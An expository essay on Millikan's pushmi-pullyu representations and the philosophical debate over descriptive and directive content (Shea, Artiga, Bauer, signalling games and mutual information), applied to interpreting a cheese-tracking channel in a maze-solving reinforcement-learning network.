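# Pushmi-pullyu representations and the direction of fit of features learned by neural networks

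## What does it mean for a state to describe the world or to direct action?

A pushmi-pullyu representation is an internal state that both describes how things are and directs what the system does about them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the term in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) for simple animal signals such as birdsong and the honeybee's dance. She took the name from a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The idea is also relevant to artificial neural networks, because researchers can now find states inside a trained network that vary with the position of whatever the network has learned to reach.

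*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through a randomly generated maze, with a piece of cheese as the target. Partway through its computation, the network produces a grid of numbers with high values at the position corresponding to the cheese. The same numbers can be read as a description (the cheese is there) or as an instruction (go there). If the grid is a description, some later part of the network has to turn a fact about the cheese into a movement, whereas if it is an instruction, the grid already specifies what the mouse should do and the later layers only have to carry it out.

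The network receives an image of the maze, each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones, and the last step gives a probability for each possible move. This mapping from observations to action probabilities is the network's policy. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every image, while the parameters that govern the arithmetic (about 3.5 million of them here) stay fixed once training ends. Fifteen of the layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same small filters at every position, so positions in its output correspond roughly to positions in the image. Each grid of output is called a channel. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. The maze is a grid of 25 by 25 squares, so each activation in one of these channels corresponds to a small patch of the maze. "Feature" is a looser term for anything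 in the activations that varies with something identifiable. A feature can be a whole channel, a single unit, or a weighted combination of many units, which researchers call a direction.

Langosco and colleagues had trained the maze network by reinforcement learning. In this method, a training program lets the network act, issues a number called a reward when the network succeeds (here, when the mouse reaches the cheese), and adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions that led to reward more probable. The reward doesn't label any channel as a map or a command, so a researcher has to work out a channel's role from how the network produces the channel's values and what it then does with them.

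### Representation, vehicle and content

If we call the grid a representation of the cheese's position, we claim more than that the two vary together. A representation is an internal state that stands for some condition and can be wrong about it or fail to bring it about. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) describes mental representations as physical things with meaning. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state, such as ink on paper, cells firing in a brain, or a pattern of activations, and the content is what the vehicle is about. "It is raining" and "il pleut" are different vehicles with the same content.

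Shea gives the example of a rat that works out a route to food using cells in its hippocampus that fire according to where the rat is. If the cells fire as though the rat were somewhere else, it sets off in the wrong direction. Each neuron can still drive the next just as it does on a successful trip, because the mistake lies in the relation between the firing and the rat's actual position, which the neurons have no separate access to. This makes error puzzling, but also useful in explanations, since misrepresentation explains why the rat failed to reach the food, just as correct representation explains why it succeeds on other trips.

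Correlation alone leaves no room for error of this kind. Smoke raises the probability of fire, but smoke without fire is not mistaken about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat nearby, but one day a small fox causes it. Intuitively, Joan is wrong. On the crude theory, however, the fox is now among the belief's causes, so the belief's content must be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", and Joan is right. The theory would count any other apparent error as correct for the same reason. A close match between a channel and the position of the cheese therefore cannot establish by itself that the channel represents the cheese, let alone whether it describes the world or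 directs action.

### One list, two uses

The standard illustration of those two ways comes from *Intention* (1957), a book on action by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine when the list has "butter" on it. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective has also written "butter", that mistake is in the record, and changing the word is the right way to correct it. It makes no difference whether the man wrote the list himself or got it from his wife, because his intention and her order stand in the same relation to what he buys, while the detective's record stands in a different one.

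Anscombe's example has two lists written by different people. Millikan, who credits the thought to Anscombe, uses a single grocery list that could serve as either a shopping list or an inventory of what is already in the bag. This version is more helpful for thinking about networks because the list and the condition it specifies, that these groceries are in this bag, are the same in both uses. If the list and the bag disagree, the mistake is in the bag when the list is used for shopping and in the list when it is used as an inventory. Examining the list alone therefore wouldn't reveal which kind it is.

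Descriptive content is correct when the world already is as the state represents it. Directive content is satisfied when the system brings about the condition that the content specifies, which may be as modest as a limb moving in a certain way. Philosophers also say that a state has a mind-to-world direction of fit if it ought to match the world, and a world-to-mind direction of fit if the world ought to come to match it. Belief is the usual example of the first and desire of the second. If one person believes there is milk in the fridge and another wants there to be, but there is none, the first person is wrong and should revise the belief. The second has an unsatisfied desire, but the lack of milk is no reason to give it up and may well be a reason to buy some.

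The example was applied to belief and desire only later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* points out that her passage concerns two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it correctly or by intentionally doing it, and that the reading in terms of mental states spread only after work by John Searle in 1975. The distinction between kinds of state can hold even if Anscombe did not draw it. But the example is clear because the people in the story gave the two lists their roles. It does not explain how a state inside a brain or a network could come to have one role or the other when nobody assigned it.

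We also can't tell whether a state describes the world or directs action just from the fact that the world doesn't match it. Suppose one person believes it will rain tomorrow and another wants it to. If the day stays dry, the world fails to match both states at the same time. The belief is false and the desire is unfulfilled, but that difference depends on what each state was supposed to do. Shea concedes that philosophers have found it hard to draw the distinction precisely.

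### Content or attitude?

Belief and desire also suggest that a state that describes and a state that directs can have the same content, say that the door is open, and differ in the attitude someone takes towards it. In Jerry Fodor's image, the same mental sentence can go into a "belief box" or a "desire box", and the box determines what the mind does with it.

Shea counts the difference as part of the content. For him "the door is open" and "open the door" are two contents, even though both involve the same condition of the door. One reason is that a state's role in the system makes it a description of an open door or an instruction to open one, and a theory of content should explain this as well as the shared condition. The other is that the picture of boxes assumes a system can move a vehicle from one role to the other. Shea finds that plausible for human beliefs and desires, and he finds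 a few simpler cases of it, but it is not a general feature of the systems he examines. Millikan similarly holds that there is no content prior to any attitude, because "content is an aspect of attitude".

This dispute is partly about words in the case of human beings, but for a network it affects what a researcher looks for. Someone with the boxes in mind will expect to find a neutral marker for the cheese's position and a separate tag that makes it a belief or a goal. A trained network may contain no such tag, and its absence would not show that the channel lacked a role. With Shea's usage, a researcher can ask directly which condition the channel stands for and whether it describes that condition or directs the system towards it. This usage also allows for one vehicle to have both descriptive and directive content, as Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states do.

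### Teleosemantics

The idea of fault applies to people, and it needs a replacement before we can use it for neurons or activations. In teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on function, the replacement comes from biology. Very roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, even most of the time. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, though many blinks keep out nothing. Functions usually come from natural selection, but several of these theories also allow learning to create them. If an animal gets a peanut whenever it reaches to the right after a light comes on, it keeps the habit because the light went with a peanut, and on such a theory that history can give the inner state behind the habit a function. Millikan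 adds that a representation always stands between a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. The philosopher David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that hear it are the consumers. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, which helps them survive if there is a leopard nearby, so the call's truth condition is that a leopard is present. A monkey that gives this call on seeing a harmless animal has made a false call, even though that animal caused it, so the theory allows the kind of error that the crude causal theory could not. Directive states can fail too. A desire has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it towards its own fulfilment, and it keeps that function even if nothing could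 fulfil it, as with the desire to square the circle.

### Examining a feature from inside

In a network, unlike in most animals, a researcher can read every internal number and change any of them. The simplest method, probing, only reads them. The researcher records a feature's activations on many inputs and uses them to train a small separate model to predict some fact, such as the coordinates of the cheese. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information about that fact, but it may be that no later layer uses it.

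Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature. The researcher removes the feature, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average value, and checks what the network can no longer do. Clamping fixes an activation at a chosen value while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Mini and colleagues, for example, set one activation in one channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand. The channel was then strongly active at a place the researchers chose, whether or not there was any cheese. But the network might never produce a hand-picked value itself, so an odd response may only reflect the unusual value.

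Resampling avoids part of this difficulty. The researcher runs the network on a second maze, copies the feature's activations, and substitutes them for the ones the network computed on the first. The network does produce these values, although they may be inconsistent with the activations left in place. A second maze with the cheese in the same position serves as a control, because if the feature affects behaviour only through the cheese's position, the substitution should not change the mouse's behaviour. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should move through the first maze as though the cheese were in that other position.

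Suppose a researcher clamps the channel so that it marks an empty corner, and the mouse goes there. Both readings of the channel predict this. The network may now misrepresent where the cheese is, while its later layers still steer towards cheese, or it may be carrying out a new instruction. A forged entry on a grocery list is ambiguous in the same way, because it can change what someone does whether the list is a shopping list or an inventory. If someone adds "butter" to a shopping list, the shopper comes home with butter. If they add it to an inventory, the cook goes to the fridge for butter that isn't there. The difference appears only after someone finds the shelf empty, when the cook would cross "butter" off the inventory but a shopper would leave it on the shopping list and go out to buy some.

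## How can one state do both, and does it follow that every state does?

The cook and the shopper behave differently in front of the empty shelf because each has another state besides the list. The cook also wants butter, and the shopper also has beliefs about where to buy it, so either can revise one state and keep the other. A chick that runs to its mother's food call and finds nothing to eat may have no state that corresponds to a corrected inventory or an unfinished errand. Millikan proposed that the call describes and directs at once, without relying on a separate description and a separate instruction.

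### The hen's call and the bee's dance

Millikan's definitions allow one state to be both directive and descriptive, because a state that has the function of helping to produce an effect can also have a condition that its users depend on. She defines every directive representation as she does a desire, by its function of guiding its users to bring about the condition that would satisfy it. A representation is descriptive if its users need some condition to hold for their use of it to succeed, other than by luck. Her example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Its owner may use it to stay dry or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and both uses depend on the umbrella being in the closet.

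When a hen finds food, she gives a particular call, and her chicks come to her and eat. The producer is the mechanism in the hen that makes the call, and its function is to make it where there is food. The consumer is the mechanism in the chick that responds, and its function is to take the chick to the hen. Both mechanisms have lasted because chicks that respond this way get fed, which happens only if the call moves them and there is food where it comes from. Because the call's function is to move the chicks, it has directive content, something like "come here now and eat". It also has descriptive content, something like "here's food now", because coming is worthwhile only if there is food.

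The call's descriptive content is about food and its directive content is about what the chicks do, so either can fail without the other. If the hen calls when there is no food, the call is false even if the chicks come running. If there is food but something frightens the chicks away, the call is true but its directive content is not satisfied.

These verdicts assume that selection has preserved the call only because it brings chicks to food, and that the call acts on the chicks directly. If a chick first formed the belief that there was food by the hen, then drew on a desire to eat and worked out that it should go there, the call would only supply it with a fact. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that the call acts directly, but she offers no experimental evidence.

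The honeybee's dance has more structure. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, waggling along the middle. The angle of the waggling run to the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the length of the run to the distance. In an example with invented figures from the philosopher Marc Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), a short waggle at a right angle to gravity sends the other bees 200 metres with the sun to their left.

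The producer is the mechanism that makes the dance vary with the position of the nectar, and the consumer is the mechanism in the other bees that makes their flight vary with the dance. We can write L(d) for the location that corresponds to a dance d, and F(d) for the flight that d has the function of causing. Foraging succeeds when there is nectar at L(d) and F(d) ends there. The dance is correct if the nectar is at L(d), and its directive content is satisfied if the bees make the flight F(d) and collect the nectar. Millikan emphasises that a different dance would change both contents together. A change in the environment therefore changes the bees' behaviour without their having to reason from one to the other.

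In Millikan's theory, functions come from history, but a dance can have a function even if it has never occurred before because nobody in the hive has found nectar at exactly that spot. Millikan explains this with the chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism for matching the animal's background. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has ever encountered, its colour pattern still has the function of hiding it, because a mechanism with that function produced the pattern by its usual rule. A new dance gets its function in the same way, so it can be wrong about a place that no earlier dance indicated.

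The theory also explains why the dance is about nectar rather than about the light that reached the forager's eyes. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (2001), a commentary on a psychological theory of perception and action, Millikan holds that even the most primitive representations are mostly about distal affairs, meaning things out in the world. The dance fits this claim because a 200-metre flight helps the bees only if there is nectar at the end, whatever happened at the dancer's eyes.

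Millikan cites evidence from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel that bees have an inner map of their surroundings, and that the dance first leads a bee to mark the nectar's location on it. The dance would then seem only to describe where the nectar is, and the flight would be a separate, later step. She replies that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to that place and collect nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation. A dance whose only immediate function is to produce such a mark is one too.

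Much depends on that "only ever". In a footnote she reports that bees do not respond to a dance that places nectar where, in their experience, there is a large body of water. Perhaps the bee compares the location with what it already knows about the place and rejects the claim, in which case the mark serves partly as a description before any flight. But a simple block on flying out over water would also keep the bee from responding, without the bee assessing whether the nectar is there. She doesn't establish which of these happens, and she draws no conclusion from the finding.

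### Why the double state comes first

Although the hen's call both describes and directs, Millikan thinks it is simpler than a pure belief or a pure desire. Suppose an animal has a purely descriptive state that represents water to the north. The state is useless unless the animal also represents a goal that the fact bears on, such as drinking. A purely directive state, to drink, is equally useless to an animal that represents nothing about where water is. To benefit from either, the animal has to combine the two and derive a third state, to go north. This step, which philosophers call practical inference, requires a mechanism that can match facts with relevant goals and draw the conclusion. An animal without such a mechanism would gain nothing from pure beliefs or pure desires, but it could live well with states like the hen's call.

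An animal with separate beliefs and desires can store information it has no immediate use for, and it can represent a goal before it knows how to reach it. Millikan expects these separate states to have evolved after inner pushmi-pullyu representations. She infers this from a general pattern in evolution, in which organisms often become more complex by dividing a structure with several purposes into specialised ones. She does not describe the intermediate steps, a gap that Artiga later emphasises.

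She also doubts that humans have stopped using double states. Her main candidate in human thought is the intention. Someone's intention to spend Friday in Leeds helps to get them there. They also need to know where they will be on Friday when a friend suggests dinner in London that day, and it would be wasteful for the brain to build a second representation of the same future. So the intention may also describe what the person is going to do. Its descriptive and directive contents are then the same, whereas those of the hen's call differ. A change in the person's goals also changes the future that the intention describes.

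Social norms are another candidate. A parent may say "we don't eat peas with our fingers" because a child is doing so. For Millikan, the sentence's function is to produce both an expectation about how people behave and an intention to behave likewise, and people keep using sentences of this form because they do both. Thoughts about what a teacher or the chair of a meeting does may work in the same way. Millikan speculates that such thoughts help hold societies together, because they let people play their own parts while relying on others to play theirs.

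Millikan's treatment of perception matters more for the later dispute. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive affordances, or opportunities for action, so that an animal sees a ledge as something to climb and a gap as something to pass through. Millikan thinks such a percept both describes the layout of the surroundings and directs the movements that the layout permits. She counts it as directive because there would be no point in representing what an animal can do unless the animal sometimes did it.

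### What "not a conjunction" rules out

In ordinary logic, anyone who accepts "p and q" can reason from p alone, and anyone who accepts p and q separately can combine them. Millikan says that a pushmi-pullyu representation is not merely a conjunction of a description and a directive. The philosopher Mark Bauer (2020) takes this to mean that the two parts can't be separated or combined in these ways. On his reading, an organism that can isolate the descriptive part and use it as a premise has in effect produced a purely descriptive state. The original must then have been a conjunction, and so not a pushmi-pullyu representation in Millikan's sense.

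Bauer's condition is about what the organism can do with the state. The fact that we can write "there is food here" and "come here" as two English sentences doesn't show that the chick can separate them. If a chick that wasn't hungry could remember from the call that there was food by the fence, and go back for it in the evening, it would be using the description without the instruction. A more capable animal might still meet the condition while using the whole state in reasoning, provided it never separated the description from the instruction.

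Shea uses the term more loosely, for any state that has both kinds of content. One of his examples is the motor command for raising the right arm, whose function is to make the arm go up. Other parts of the motor system also respond to the command, by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis before the senses could detect that the arm has moved. Those adjustments keep the body upright only if the arm goes up, so for them the command also describes the arm as about to be raised. Shea counts it as a pushmi-pullyu representation. It is doubtful that the command meets Bauer's condition, because the balancing system relies only on the description and would work just as well with a state that tracked the arm without moving it.

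Millikan's own example of intentions has the same difficulty. Someone who turns down dinner in London because they intend to be in Leeds is using the descriptive content of the intention as a premise, which Bauer's condition forbids. Either Millikan means something weaker by "not merely conjunctions" than Bauer does, or some of her examples do not satisfy her own condition. Bauer would restrict the examples. He holds that the notion of a pushmi-pullyu representation is clearly useful for explaining very simple organisms, but has little or no use for explaining affordances, human thought and language, or the signals of complex animals.

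A network channel that marks the cheese's position would be pushmi-pullyu in Shea's looser sense even if one later circuit used it only as a fact and another only as a command. It would be pushmi-pullyu in the strict sense only if no part of the network could use the cheese's position except to head for it.

### Artiga's argument that every representation directs

Artiga argues that if the hen's call has both descriptive and directive content for the reasons Millikan gives, then every representation has both. His argument uses her notion of a Normal explanation, which explains how a trait performed its function on the past occasions when it did so. For a heart, this explanation includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses, but its least detailed version leaves out where the impulses come from.

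Red-backed salamanders, for example, look for food less when the water around them carries the odour of predators, and this has benefited them only when there was a predator about. The least detailed explanation of the behaviour's success therefore mentions a predator, and so, as with the monkeys' leopard call, the inner state behind the behaviour represents that a predator is nearby. Artiga then argues from four premises, which run as follows in slightly simplified form:

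1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making the state when some condition holds, and the consumer has the function of producing some effect or set of effects.
2. For any state in that position, there is a condition that the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success has to mention, and there are effects that the state has the function of making the consumer produce.
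3. The state descriptively represents that condition.
4. The state directively represents those effects.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. Because the premises are meant to express what it is to be a representation, Artiga holds that this is necessarily true of all representations, not just those that animals happen to have.

Millikan and Papineau want to say that some human states only describe or only direct, so they cannot accept that every representation does both. Artiga thinks this conclusion also removes the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations. Many philosophers found them attractive as a starting point from which evolution could have separated beliefs from desires. If every representation is necessarily double, that separation never happened, and one could just as well adopt what Artiga calls the Simple Account, on which simple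 states have only descriptive content. He leaves open whether to give up the double states or revise the theory of content, but he thinks the argument explains why Millikan finds so many double states, in birdsong, percepts, intentions and the remarks of people chairing meetings.

One could object to the second premise that a producer only has to help its consumer, and that it can do so without making the consumer do anything in particular. Artiga replies that in this theory, helping a consumer can only mean helping it perform its function.

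A more promising objection is that a belief, unlike a dance, isn't tied to any particular behaviour. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a state coupled when its causes and effects are tightly connected, and decoupled when it may lead to many different actions. Papineau has suggested that a state loses its directive content when it no longer serves any specific behavioural routine. In a 2004 book that Artiga quotes, Millikan likewise says that some representations of an object's properties are not pushmi-pullyu, because how the animal will use them isn't settled in advance.

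Artiga answers with an imaginary colony of beavers. Real beavers slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and the others escape. In the imaginary colony, some hide, some run, some go to guard the burrow, some swim towards the splash to attack, and some stop and think. A supporter of Millikan's theory can still say that the splash means danger, because danger is what made each response useful. But the supporter must then assume a definite set of responses, since many other things a splash might prompt are irrelevant to what it means. So the splash has the function of producing some set of effects, however broad, and by the fourth premise it directs the beavers to produce them. Artiga describes a set of effects, while Shea restates the result as a disjunction, to hide or run or guard the burrow, and so on. For the umbrella belief, the disjunction would include fetching the umbrella,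 concluding that Susan has been round, and everything else the belief could be used for.

We can't tell whether a state is double or pure by counting the behaviours it can lead to. Artiga gives the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, but only when it is hungry. The rat's state has two possible outcomes, yet Millikan would still call it pushmi-pullyu. Artiga says that any other property used to separate double states from pure ones must be a fact about the organism that doesn't depend on an observer, and must explain why the two kinds differ in content rather than just in complexity. He doubts that there is one, because teleosemantics treats all representations as lying on a continuum from chemical messengers in the blood to human beliefs.

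### Which premise fails?

Millikan replied in 2023 because papers and dissertations were treating Artiga's argument as definitive. She holds that he misunderstands her position and that his summary of her theory omits central features that are incompatible with his conclusion.

Bauer's defence does not depend on whether she is right about that. He points out that the reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations is independent of teleosemantics: the notion helps to explain how some organisms adjust their behaviour to changes in their surroundings without inference. If a theory of content can't accommodate the notion, Bauer thinks the theory is at fault. This defends the notion for simple organisms, but it doesn't help to decide whether the umbrella belief is double as well. Bauer also thinks that a state which plays no part in inference is at best a borderline case of representation,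 so the states that best fit Millikan's strict definition would be the ones that least clearly represent anything.

Shea objects to the disjunction itself. In his theory, a state has only those contents that help to explain how the system does what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. Suppose someone believes the umbrella is in the hall closet and goes there before going out in the rain. The umbrella's being there helps to explain why the trip to the closet succeeds. Adding that this trip is one item on an enormous list of things the belief might have prompted explains nothing more, and no plausible account of the person's reasoning would include a step that represented the whole list. Shea adds that a great many different representations would have the same directive content. The list for a belief about a ladder in the garage would be just as open-ended as the list for the umbrella,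 and hard to tell apart from it. He thinks Millikan can reply in a similar way, since she too derives directive content from an explanation of how the consumer behaves.

The weak point is the fourth premise, that a state directs whatever it has the function of making its consumer produce. Artiga presents it as Millikan's own view and quotes her definition in support. But the definition also requires that the state guide its users so that they produce its satisfaction condition. The hen's call does this, because it leads the chicks to one outcome, but the umbrella belief leads one person to the closet and keeps another away, if the second is playing hide-and-seek and knows that someone is about to go out in the rain. What each of them tries to bring about depends on what they want. Artiga is right that we need to know the relevant range of behaviours before we can say what a belief describes,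 but something can help to fix a content without being part of it. The imaginary beavers' responses determine that the splash means danger because all of them are useful only if there is danger, and this requires no further content that lists the responses.

Beavers may respond to the splash by hiding, running or guarding the burrow, but these behaviours serve much the same end, so it would be fair to say that the splash directs them to protect themselves by whatever means they have. The splash is then pushmi-pullyu despite the variety of responses. The uses of the umbrella belief share no end except satisfying its owner's desires, and all beliefs share that end. This suggests the property that Artiga asks for. A state has directive content if it has the function of guiding its user towards some outcome specific to that state. Whether it has this function depends on the mechanism and its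 history rather than on an observer. The function bears directly on content, because without such an outcome there is nothing in particular for the state to direct.

This criterion counts against one of Millikan's own examples. She called perceived affordances directive because representing them would be pointless unless the animal sometimes acted on them. But she says much the same about pure descriptions, which have no use unless they combine with goals. If being pointless without action made a state directive, beliefs would be directive too, and Artiga's conclusion would follow. An animal that sees a ledge may climb it, sit on it or go round it, depending on its goals, so many percepts look more like the umbrella belief than like the dance. Her later remark about representations of properties, which Artiga quotes, also suggests this.

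The other half of the argument, that every directive state also describes, is harder to dismiss. When a consumer acts on an instruction, some condition must always hold for the action to succeed, and by the third premise the instruction describes that condition. Shea's discussion of a choice task suggests an answer. The correct choice depends on the colour of a display on some trials and on its direction of motion on others. The inner state that drives a left-hand choice correlates with the display being mostly red or mostly moving left, but other states already carry the information about colour, motion and the type of trial. Since this disjunction explains nothing further, Shea concludes that the state only directs. A defender of Artiga could still claim that the state describes a simpler condition, that the left-hand choice is the one that will be rewarded. Whether it does depends on whether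 this condition helps to explain the system's success beyond what the earlier states already account for.

Artiga's objection about origins also still stands. Even if purely descriptive and purely directive states are possible, Millikan doesn't explain how beliefs and desires evolved from states that are both descriptive and directive. She says only that an animal would need practical inference before the separate states were of any use.

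The failure of the fourth premise matters for trained networks because any feature that affects a policy's output affects action in some way. If that were enough for directive content, any channel whose ablation changed the mouse's route would be directive, whether it was the maze network's cheese channel or a channel that marked the walls. But a wall channel helps the mouse reach the cheese by many different routes, and it need not specify where the mouse should go.

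## What makes a state directive rather than descriptive?

A state needs more than an effect on behaviour to be directive. Philosophers have proposed three further criteria: how the state helps explain the system's success, how tightly it is connected to what the system does, and whether it can lead to the same result through different behaviours. A state can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a nerve cell that always makes the same muscle contract is tightly connected to behaviour but can't reach the same result through different behaviours.

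### Explaining the system's success

Shea thinks that the world causes many descriptive states and that many directive states cause behaviour, but that these causal relations don't determine whether a state is descriptive or directive. Suppose a cell in a frog's eye fires in response to patches of light that attract flies, so that the light comes before the fly. The firing could represent where the fly is, even though no fly caused it, because the frog catches something only if a fly is there.

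His own definitions depend on what he calls task functions. Roughly, these are outcomes that a system can produce in a range of circumstances, and that have become a stable part of what it does through evolution, through learning or because they help the organism to survive. Suppose an internal state R correlates with a condition C, and this correlation itself helps to explain how the system performs its task functions, rather than merely accompanying another correlation that does. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

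- R has the directive content *produce C* if R's producing C is part of the explanation.
- R has the descriptive content *C obtains* if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of the explanation, by a route that does not go through R's producing C.

An instruction to get sugar would be pointless if the animal already had the sugar, whereas a description serves its purpose when its condition already holds or will hold by the time the system acts on it.

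The last clause of the second definition is needed because effective instructions make their own conditions likely. An animal that represents "get sugar" will usually have sugar soon afterwards, which helps explain why learning preserved the mechanism. Without the clause, every effective instruction would also count as a description of its own success, and half of Artiga's conclusion would follow immediately.

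The clause still allows a state to be both directive and descriptive. For example, the balancing system also uses the command to raise the right arm as a sign that the arm is about to go up. One might object that the arm is up only because the command raised it, so the explanation does involve R producing C. Shea replies that the balancing adjustments depend on the arm being up, whatever raised it, so the command also has descriptive content.

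A small change in the wiring would change this verdict. In some models of motor control, a copy of the command goes to a mechanism that predicts the resulting position of the body, so that the system can correct the movement before sensory feedback arrives. Shea counts the command in these models as purely directive, because a further step turns the copy into a separate state that describes the expected result. The distinction is a fine one, because any mechanism that uses a command has to transform it somehow, and the verdict depends on when we count the product as a new state. This question would come up constantly in a neural network, where every layer transforms the output of the one before.

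The same vehicle can also be descriptive at one time and directive at another. Place cells, which are cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire according to its location, normally describe where the rat is. Shea imagines how they could also guide the rat along a route it has worked out. The cell for the next location, y, becomes active, and a mechanism calculates the difference between this activity and the activity for the rat's present location. The rat moves to reduce the difference, which takes it to y, and the process repeats for the next location. The cell's content is "move to y" while it serves as the target, and "I am at y" when the rat arrives and its senses drive the cell.

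This example is hypothetical and only illustrates the definitions. Unlike the arm-raising command, the place cell never has both roles at once, so it isn't a pushmi-pullyu representation. A recording of the cell alone might look the same in either role. To tell the roles apart, a researcher would need to know what had activated the cell and how the rest of the system was using its activity.

### Measuring the connection to behaviour

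Shea's criterion requires a good explanation of how the whole system works, which we often don't have. It would be easier to measure how closely a state is connected to the world on one side and to behaviour on the other. Philosophers have done this with signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes the simplest version, which has two states of the world, two messages and two acts. A sender observes the state and chooses a message, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players gain if the receiver performs it. Neither message means anything at the start, but through evolution or trial and error the players can come to coordinate perfectly.

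The message then carries as much information as possible about both the current state and the act that will follow, as Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals*. We could therefore translate it as "there is a hawk" or as "hide", and nothing in the game favours either translation. Lewis called such signals neutral, and Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, says their meanings appear to be hybrids of assertion and directive.

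Lewis proposed distinguishing directive from descriptive signals by who has to deliberate. A signal is an instruction if the sender works out what should happen and the receiver just does it, and a description if the sender only reports and the receiver has to work out what to do. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, built this into a game in which the players succeed only if the right one deliberates. He thinks the distinction also helps make sense of some animal calls. Vervet monkeys usually run up a tree as soon as they hear the leopard call, so he suggests we might read that call as an instruction. When they hear the snake call, they stand on their hind legs and look around before deciding what to do, which is more like the response to a description.

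California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far away. The calls therefore match the urgency of the danger better than they match the kind of predator. Huttegger suggests that the call for urgent danger is an instruction and the other is a description.

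Deliberation is hard to identify in simpler systems. Huttegger counts as deliberation any mechanism that processes inputs and eventually leads to an output such as a decision, and he accepts that directness is a matter of degree. But some processing comes before and after almost any internal state. Shea says none of the systems he examines deliberates in the ordinary sense, and he doesn't see how to divide their processing into automatic and non-automatic parts.

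Kevin Zollman made a different objection in 2011. As Chen reports it, a pure description should specify what the world is like but leave the act open, and a pure instruction should do the reverse. In Huttegger's game, both kinds of message specify both the state of the world and the act. Zollman therefore proposed distinguishing them by how much information a message carries about the world and how much it carries about the act.

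The standard measure is mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a variable X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values that X can take. For a fair coin it is 1 bit. If H(X|M) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know the message M, then the mutual information is

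I(M;X) = H(X) − H(X|M).

Suppose a flock of birds is equally likely to be feeding on the left or the right bank of a river. Another bird, the sender, sees which bank the flock is on and always gives the correct one of two calls. Before the call there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where the flock is, and after it there is none, so the call carries 1 bit of information about the state. If the receiver always flies to the bank that the call indicates, the call also carries 1 bit about the act.

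Now suppose that the receiver sometimes has young with it, and then flies to the opposite bank to avoid the crowd. Whether it has young is independent of where the flock is. If it has young a quarter of the time, then after a "left" call it flies to the left bank with probability 3/4 and to the right bank with probability 1/4. This leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the act, so the call carries only about 0.19 bits of information about it. If the receiver has young half the time, it is equally likely to fly to either bank after either call, so the call carries no information about the act.

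| How often the receiver has young | Bits about the state | Bits about the act | Bits about the act if we know whether it has young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the time | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By Zollman's standard, the call is neutral in the top row and a pure description in the bottom row. This fits the idea that a description has to combine with something else, here the presence of young, before it leads to a particular act. But the last column shows that the call always affects behaviour. Even in the bottom row, changing the call would send the receiver to the other bank every time. We can't see this from the calls and flights alone, because the two directions of influence cancel out on average.

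A signal can also carry information about an act without influencing it. A receiver that saw the flock for itself and ignored the call would still fly to the bank the call indicated, so the call would carry 1 bit about the act. *Signals that make a difference* argues that Skyrms's measure captures the information signals carry but not how it flows through a network of signals, which requires a causal measure. Finding out whether a state influences an act requires changing the state and checking whether the act changes.

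The amount of information a signal carries also doesn't depend on whether the signal is useful. Skyrms notes that a signal can carry as much information as possible about both state and act even if the receiver always does the wrong thing. Shea's criterion avoids this problem because it starts from what the system succeeds in doing.

Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers, who have to do different things. In one kind of stable outcome, the sender gives both receivers the same message, and each responds in its own way. The message then identifies the state but not the act, which also depends on who receives it. In the other kind, the sender gives the receivers different messages, and both respond to a given message in the same way, so the message identifies the act but not the state. According to Chen, Zollman counts the messages as descriptions in the first kind of outcome and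 instructions in the second.

These verdicts depend on averaging over the two receivers. If we look at only one of them, each message carries full information about both the state and the act, whichever outcome the players have reached. In the bird example, someone who tested only receivers without young would likewise find that the call carried 1 bit about the act. Whether a state counts as a description by this measure therefore depends on the range of circumstances we consider.

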